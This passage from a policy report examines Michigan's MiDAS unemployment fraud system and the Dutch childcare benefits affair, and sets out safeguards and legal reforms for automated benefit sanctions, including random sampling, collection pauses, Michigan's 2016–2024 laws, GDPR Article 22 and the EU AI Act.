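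Better working conditions can improve human decisions without any change in software. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, asked eight unemployment adjudicators in Colorado to write follow-up questions for old claims, sometimes with an AI tool. The tool did not improve the questions overall. In 56 percent of comparisons, however, quality reviewers preferred the questions the adjudicators wrote without the tool to those the agency had originally sent, and they preferred the originals in 26 percent. The researchers suggest that the adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, worked without the pressure of a backlog, or taken more care because they were in a study. Michigan would have had to pay for such conditions across tens of thousands of cases.

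### What fraud control cost Michigan after 2015

Michigan ended automated fraud findings in August 2015, so its later record is a rough test of the drawbacks of human decisions. The record looks poor at first. In December 2023 the state's Auditor General published its fifth audit of the Unemployment Insurance Agency's work during the pandemic. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, the agency had undercalculated 49.4 percent of fraud penalties and might have missed $840 million. It had also assessed no penalty or the wrong one in 21 of 25 sampled cases.

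The news reports differ on what the 49 percent measures. Michigan Capitol Confidential gives it as how often the penalties were too low, whereas 910 News' *Unemployment agency director testifies in House committee after audit* (2024) describes a 49 percent shortfall in the penalties. Both reports attribute much of the problem to software.

In its formal reply, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency largely agreed on this point. It said it had never programmed MiDAS to charge the required penalties on special federal benefits created during the pandemic. MiDAS could also rule on only certain kinds of fraud in those claims, such as unreported earnings, and could not penalise someone for submitting false documents to qualify.

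These faults would have lowered the penalties whether a person or MiDAS decided the cases, because MiDAS would have failed to add the penalty even after a correct finding of fraud. The $840 million therefore mostly reflects bad programming, although the published figures do not show exactly how much. It is also an estimate of the penalties the agency could have assessed, not the money it would have collected. The agency had recovered about $90 million in total since 2020.

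Some of the other problems came more from careful investigation. State law requires a weekly breakdown of earnings before the agency can find fraud over unreported wages. The agency told the auditors that it could not establish fraud when employers failed to provide one, even after its director had intervened. Some guilty claimants must have escaped as a result. Some would escape even if software applied the rule, because the agency still could not accuse people on the basis of averaged wages.

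Delay was a more direct drawback of relying on staff. The agency compares its claims with records of new hires to find people who may have returned to work. Nearly half of the cases these checks produced in the audit period were still open at the end of 2022, after an average of 316 days. The agency replied that it had three years to decide them and was hiring 30 more temporary staff.

Its wider figures show how far fraud enforcement had fallen before the pandemic, and how much it later recovered. They cover investigations into unreported earnings or work:

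| Year | Cases opened | Fraud penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,506 | $36,756 |
| 2019 | 7,782 | $372,250 |
| 2022 | 14,899 | $3,941,645 |
| 2023, part of the year | 30,938 | $12,474,874 |

The 2018 total is only slightly more than the $28,380 penalty that MiDAS had charged Patti Jo Cahoo alone. Penalty rates had come down since her case, but the agency had clearly become much less active. By 2023 it was opening at least 2,500 cases a month, compared with about 1,800 automated findings a month in the MiDAS years. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because opening a case is only the first step, but they suggest that Michigan could investigate on a large scale without automatic findings if it had the money. The agency attributed the increase to federal funding, more database checks and more effort to get answers from employers.

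Slow human approval did not cause the largest losses of the pandemic either. Outside consultants estimated that Michigan paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion on claims that probably came from impostors using other people's identities, nearly all of it in the first 90 days. For six weeks in April and May 2020, a programming error let MiDAS pay new claims before its fraud filter had screened them. The agency had also moved its entire investigations division to other work in late March. Both failures affected checks before payment, whereas the false fraud findings of 2013 to 2015 came long after claimants had been paid.

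The agency's director, Julia Dale, said it had limited resources to pursue fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). House Republicans suggested tying the agency's revenue to the penalties it recovered, 910 News reported. That would give the agency a reason to collect more, but also a stronger financial incentive to defend weak findings.

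### Delaying collection

A state that cannot afford to investigate thoroughly before every finding can at least wait to take the money. Had Michigan delayed collection until it had reviewed each contested finding, Grant Bauserman would have kept his tax refund while his protest was pending. The state, rather than the claimant, would have gone without the money during the dispute, and a state can more easily wait for a few thousand dollars.

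Michigan later halted collection of overpayments on claims filed since March 2020 while it dealt with pending protests and appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). The agency was also under a court order in a newer lawsuit. The software changes needed for the pause affected more than 1.8 million claimants and took most of a year. Building the pause into the system from the start would have taken less work.

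This safeguard protects only people who object. Most of the people MiDAS accused never appealed, so a pause for contested cases would not have protected them. Some people who owed money would also object just to delay payment, although interest on the debt would discourage this.

Dutch parents did object, often without success, so a pause in collection would have applied to more of them. But it would not have restored the monthly benefit that the division had stopped. For parents affected by the all-or-nothing rule, it would have delayed a repayment demand that the Council of State was going to uphold.

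### Checking random samples

Random checks do not depend on anyone objecting. Suppose that in early 2014 the UIA had picked 30 automated fraud findings at random and investigated each from the beginning:

- With an error rate of 10 percent: 30 × 0.10 = 3 wrong findings
- With an error rate of 85 percent: 30 × 0.85 = about 25 wrong findings

A sample of 30 cases would almost certainly have been enough to tell a 10 percent error rate from an 85 percent one. If the true rate was 10 percent, the probability of finding at least 10 wrong cases would be about one in 2,200. If it was 85 percent, the reviewers would find at least 20 wrong cases more than 99 percent of the time. They would have known that the system had to stop, even without knowing the exact error rate.

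Human approval beforehand would have worked only if the reviewers had examined the evidence independently instead of following the logic tree. They would also have needed a category for findings that the evidence could not support, such as when an employer refused to supply weekly wages.

Magesh and colleagues note that federal and state quality teams review a random sample of unemployment insurance eligibility decisions every quarter. At MiDAS's average pace, a quarterly check would have let through about 4,600 wrongful automated findings before the first results came in, far fewer than the roughly 34,000 that the agency later reversed. Checking a sample of the first week's findings before the agency sent out any notices could have prevented nearly all the wrongful findings.

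Ho and colleagues argue that agencies must measure whether people or automated systems are more likely to wrongly deprive someone. The UIA could have drawn a second sample from the cases its staff had decided, including cases where they had cleared the claimant. That sample would have supplied the information missing from the comparison of 85 and 44 percent.

In the Netherlands, where full clawbacks were lawful at the time, a sample could still have exposed the problem if inspectors had recorded each family's shortfall next to the amount it had to repay. A minister would have found it hard to overlook a list of families who had to repay €10,000 over a missing €500. The Benefits division could also have checked random applications alongside those with high risk scores, to see whether the model found errors better than chance and whether foreign parents made more of them.

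### Suspending the system automatically

An agency may keep imposing sanctions even after it learns of the errors. A rule could therefore suspend automated sanctions once too many are overturned, for example when judges reverse the sanction in more than half of at least 50 decided appeals. Judges rejected so many of Michigan's fraud findings that such a rule would have stopped MiDAS, although the judges' backlog would have delayed the suspension.

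Without such a rule, stopping a harmful system usually takes a campaign. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, most only after putting them into use. Some were dropped within days, but disabled people in Arkansas fought for three years before a state court invalidated an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care. Campaigners have to discover the harm, gather evidence, publicise it and persuade the people in charge. A threshold would remove the last step, so that stopping the system would not depend on officials who may be defending it as their own.

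Setting the threshold is difficult, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The UIA also did badly in appeals that did not involve fraud, so a limit of 50 percent might have halted its ordinary decisions too. The rule should therefore suspend penalties and collection but let benefit payments continue. It would also have to count cases the agency concedes or settles. Otherwise an agency could stay below the limit by conceding or settling cases it expected to lose, much as settlements kept some of the harshest Dutch cases from reaching a ruling.

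A threshold based on appeals would not have stopped the all-or-nothing rule before October 2019, because the division kept winning the appeals. In Michigan, the agency could have based the threshold on random samples instead, which would have avoided the backlog and the bias in who appeals. If more than 10 of the 30 sampled findings had lacked proper evidence, MiDAS would have stopped issuing fraud findings until the agency found out why.

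## What must now happen before a benefit sanction?

In Michigan, an employee must now examine the facts before the UIA can find that a claimant committed fraud. Since July 2026, the agency must also check whether the claimant qualifies for a debt waiver before it starts collecting. Dutch law requires clawbacks to be proportionate, and EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone. These rules would have prevented much of the harm in both affairs, but they do not require an agency to track how many of its sanctions are wrong.

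| Rule | Must a person examine the evidence? | Does it delay the sanction? | Must anyone monitor reversals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, fraud findings | Yes | Until an employee has decided | No |
| Michigan, collection | Only for waivers | Until the waiver review and notice | No, only waivers |
| Dutch benefits law | To judge proportionality | No, it limits the amount | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Until a person has decided | No |
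| EU AI Act | Requires human oversight | Not in itself | General monitoring, but no count of reversals |

### Michigan's ban on computer-only fraud findings

The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which took effect in April 2017, bars the UIA from finding fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" in what a claimant or employer has told it. An employee or agent must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was wilful or intentional. The *Michigan Employment Security Act* still contains the same words.

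This would have ruled out the "batch" decisions against Kristen Mendyk, Khadija Cole and Hyon Pak. It may not have helped Michelle Davison, because employees decided her case and treated her unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The ban doesn't specify whether silence can count as evidence of intent. An examiner who applies a fixed rule about silence has arguably not determined anything independently, but a claimant might have to make that argument on appeal.

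The 2016 bill dealt more directly with income spreading by barring the agency from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce someone's benefit. For benefit years that began on or after 1 May 2017, the agency also needs the employer's weekly wage figures to establish fraud over unreported earnings. In the earlier example of the worker who lost a job after nine weeks, the agency would now have to ask the employer about the other four weeks of the quarter, and an accurate answer would show that the worker had earned nothing in them.

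This change may matter more than requiring a human decision, because averaged wages had caused most of the errors that staff let through. It does not help in disputes about something other than earnings, such as whether Patti Jo Cahoo had quit her job.

The rule also depends on employers answering the UIA's requests. According to the House Fiscal Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017), an analysis of eight bills that became law that year, the UIA can charge benefits to the account of an employer that repeatedly fails to respond properly. The threshold is five failures in a year, if they make up at least 2 percent of the UIA's requests to that employer.

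In October 2015, during its dispute with Michigan, the U.S. Department of Labor sent all states a letter on how to handle overpayments. Under this guidance, a match between two databases is only a lead. Before making a finding or taking other action, a state must verify the match and let the claimant respond. Form 1713 would not meet this requirement in substance, because claimants could not respond to an accusation the form did not mention.

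### Lower penalties and better addresses

The 2017 laws replaced the old penalty scale for findings made from July 2018 onward. The penalty for a first violation now equals the overpayment, which would have reduced Cahoo's penalty from $28,380 to $7,095. The penalty for a later violation is one and a half times the overpayment, but only if the person committed it after the agency had sent proper notice of the first. Under this rule, none of the four fraud findings Pak received on one day could have counted as a repeat offence.

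People accused of fraud also gained access to the state's advocacy programme, which had previously excluded them. The help depends on funding, and the agency must try to recover the cost from anyone finally found to have committed fraud. That could discourage innocent people from seeking help if they are unsure of winning. The UIA supported the bills, and the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the Michigan Chamber of Commerce testified in favour of them.

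When the agency sends a notice of fraud, it must now ask the state's motor vehicle and tax departments and the postal service for other addresses, and send the notice to the most recent one as well as the address on file. If evidence shows that a notice went to the wrong address, the Michigan Legislature requires the agency to reconsider the case. In fraud cases, it can do so for up to three years, compared with one year before the reform.

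Mendyk might still have missed that deadline. The agency mailed two of her fraud findings in November 2013, and she says she learned of them in 2017. The address search would have made her more likely to hear about them in time. But the search applies only to the finding, not to the earlier questionnaire, so a claimant who has moved can still miss the chance to explain before the agency decides.

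### Saunders and the timing of collection

A later class action, *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, concerned when the agency may collect repayments, not how it finds fraud. During the pandemic, the agency ordered workers to repay benefits before it had determined whether they had protested on time, or at all. According to the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024), a surge in claims under federal pandemic programmes had overwhelmed its computer system.

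Workers filed the suit in January 2022, and Judge Brock Swartzle of the Michigan Court of Claims ordered a pause in collection. In May 2025, he approved a final settlement of $55 million in which the agency did not admit liability. More than 23,000 workers had filed claims, so the fund averages about $2,400 per claimant before fees and other costs.

Under the settlement, the agency will not collect an overpayment until the claimant has exhausted their protest and appeal rights and had a chance to request a waiver (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, 2025). Swartzle ended the general pause at the same time. As it prepared to resume collection, the agency planned to send debtors a reminder and then a Form 1088 with the amount owed and information about waivers (TNCP News, *UIA notifies claimants collections will resume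 this month on overpaid benefits*).

This promise would have helped Grant Bauserman, who protested on time, but not Davison, who says she first learned of her debt when the tax authorities took her refund.

The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 238* (2024), in force since 17 July 2026, goes some way towards protecting people who do not object. Before starting to recover an overpayment, the agency must itself check whether the claimant qualifies for either of two waivers:

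- The claimant reported the wrong wages without meaning to mislead, and the employer supplied no wage information or inaccurate information.
- The overpayment resulted from an administrative or clerical error by the agency.

The agency must then send a notice that gives its conclusion or lists the information it still needs, and explain how the claimant can appeal. A third waiver, for financial hardship, still requires an application. Claimants can now apply up to four times a year, and according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Law Changes*, the agency does not begin collection until they have exhausted their appeals over a refused waiver.

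The new Michigan law also extends waivers for the agency's own error to money it has already taken. These waivers now apply from the date of the error. Under the previous version, only hardship waivers could cover past payments.

None of these waivers is available to someone who made an intentional false statement, so a claimant wrongly found to have committed fraud loses the protections that an ordinary debtor has. People in the position of MiDAS's victims still depend mainly on the quality of the original finding and on their right to protest it.

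Every January the agency must tell the Michigan Legislature how many people applied for hardship waivers, how many succeeded at each level from the agency to the courts, and why the others failed. The Legislature does not require the same figures for fraud findings, although they would have revealed MiDAS's record within a year or so.

A bill from the Michigan Legislature (2025) would set a firmer time limit by barring the agency from seeking repayment three or more years after it paid the benefit. The bill would apply only to claims made after it takes effect. Under the existing limits, the agency can keep collecting debts that it established in time.

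### What MiDAS's replacement may decide

MiUI, which the UIA ordered from the consulting firm Deloitte, replaced MiDAS in November 2026. The agency chose Deloitte in November 2022 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). When it signed the contract in April 2023, it called the system uFACTS (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The agency had expected the whole system to be running in 2025, but the part that handles employers' taxes opened in February 2026 and the benefits part on 9 November.

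The ban on computer-only fraud findings applies to any software the agency uses. MiUI may compare records and flag a claim, but an employee must decide whether the claimant meant to deceive. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *General MiUI Questions* says links to other databases will "accurately identify fraudulent claims". Those links, like MiDAS's cross-matching, can find discrepancies but cannot establish intent.

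The ban does not cover an ordinary overpayment, which involves no accusation of dishonesty. But if Judge Lawson was right that Michigan law does not let a computer program determine the facts of a claim, MiUI could calculate an overpayment, but a person would have to decide that the claimant owed it. The agency's public description of MiUI does not specify which decisions the software makes by itself.

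Briscoe reported that state officials want MiUI to handle routine tasks so that staff can concentrate on complex claims. That division is reasonable if the agency correctly decides which cases are routine. MiDAS treated a wage mismatch followed by no reply from the claimant as routine, although such cases particularly needed a person's attention.

The agency closed its online, phone and office services for a week while it moved current and historical claimant records to MiUI, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). If the move damages records, as the earlier move from the mainframe to MiDAS apparently did, an examiner who sees a gap in a file will need to consider that the agency may have caused it.

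Under MiUI, claimants can also no longer certify or file a new claim by phone. More people may therefore ask a relative to certify for them, which MiDAS treated as a sign of fraud.

### Dutch law after the all-or-nothing rule

After the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, the Dutch parliament changed the law in 2020 to require the Benefits division to consider proportionality when setting and reclaiming childcare benefit. Parliament also adopted a hardship clause, which the cabinet had left out in 2004, for cases where the ordinary rules would have a grossly unfair result.

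The family in the earlier example should now have to repay about €417 instead of €10,000. But proportionality limits only the amount reclaimed, and does not by itself stop an official from suspending a benefit on a weak suspicion, as managers did to the parents in Eindhoven.

The division stopped using the risk classification model in 2020. It now receives monthly figures from childcare providers and can compare them with what parents have reported, so it can warn a family during the year. For example, a family that reports 100 hours a month but uses only 80, at €7 an hour and a benefit rate of 80 percent, receives €112 too much each month. A warning after two months would leave a debt of €224, compared with €1,344 if the division checked only after the end of the year.

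Since December 2022 the Dutch government has also had a public register in which agencies describe their algorithms. Journalists and researchers can learn from it that a selection model exists, which parents in the affair had little chance of discovering. But a parent cannot learn from it why an official is examining her application, and publishing a description does not test whether the model selects foreign parents too often. In 2025 the data protection authority requested a plan to test the tax authority's selection tools, which addresses the lack of testing more directly.

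The most far-reaching reform would replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers. Dutch cabinets have planned to cover about 96 percent of the price, up to a maximum, for working parents at every income level. They have postponed the planned start from 2025 to 2029. Parents would no longer receive advances based on an estimate of their income, so a pay rise could not create a debt. The government would still need to check whether parents work and decide who repays if they do not.

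### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Its exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Dutch law uses this exception for public tasks, but only if the decision does not involve profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as someone's reliability or behaviour.

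A Dutch agency can therefore let software calculate a benefit from a family's income and hours. It would find a system like MiDAS much harder to defend, because inferring dishonesty from a person's answers looks like evaluating their behaviour, and MiDAS also had few safeguards.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A company or agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a person issue the final decision.

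The Dutch risk model would be a borderline case under this ruling. If an official really examined the family's papers, the final decision did not depend heavily on the score. But the score determined whose payment the system held back. That delay may not have significantly affected a family waiting for a small increase, but a first-time applicant who received nothing during the check would have a better argument that the effect was significant.

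Article 22 would not have protected the Eindhoven parents, because managers stopped their benefits without relying on an automated decision. It also does not cover cases where an official correctly applies a disproportionate rule.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Before first using the system, the authority must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, with the power to override it. Once the system is in use, the authority must monitor how it works and keep its logs. People affected by a decision can ask the authority to explain the system's part in it.

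These duties address several of the Dutch failures. Officials did not know why a parent had a high score, and the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the results. An assessment before use might also have led someone to question the citizenship indicator. But the Act lets officials follow a recommendation as soon as they have considered it, and the duty to monitor a system does not explicitly include counting decisions that are later overturned.

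The Act would probably cover the Dutch model, which selected people for a check, but not MiDAS, which decided that people had committed fraud. The EU's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and MiDAS's logic trees were rules of that kind. The Dutch model was trained on past applications, so it is much closer to the definition.

Under the Act as adopted, most of the duties for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for systems such as those used in public benefits until December 2027 at the latest. The adopted Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems they were already using comply.
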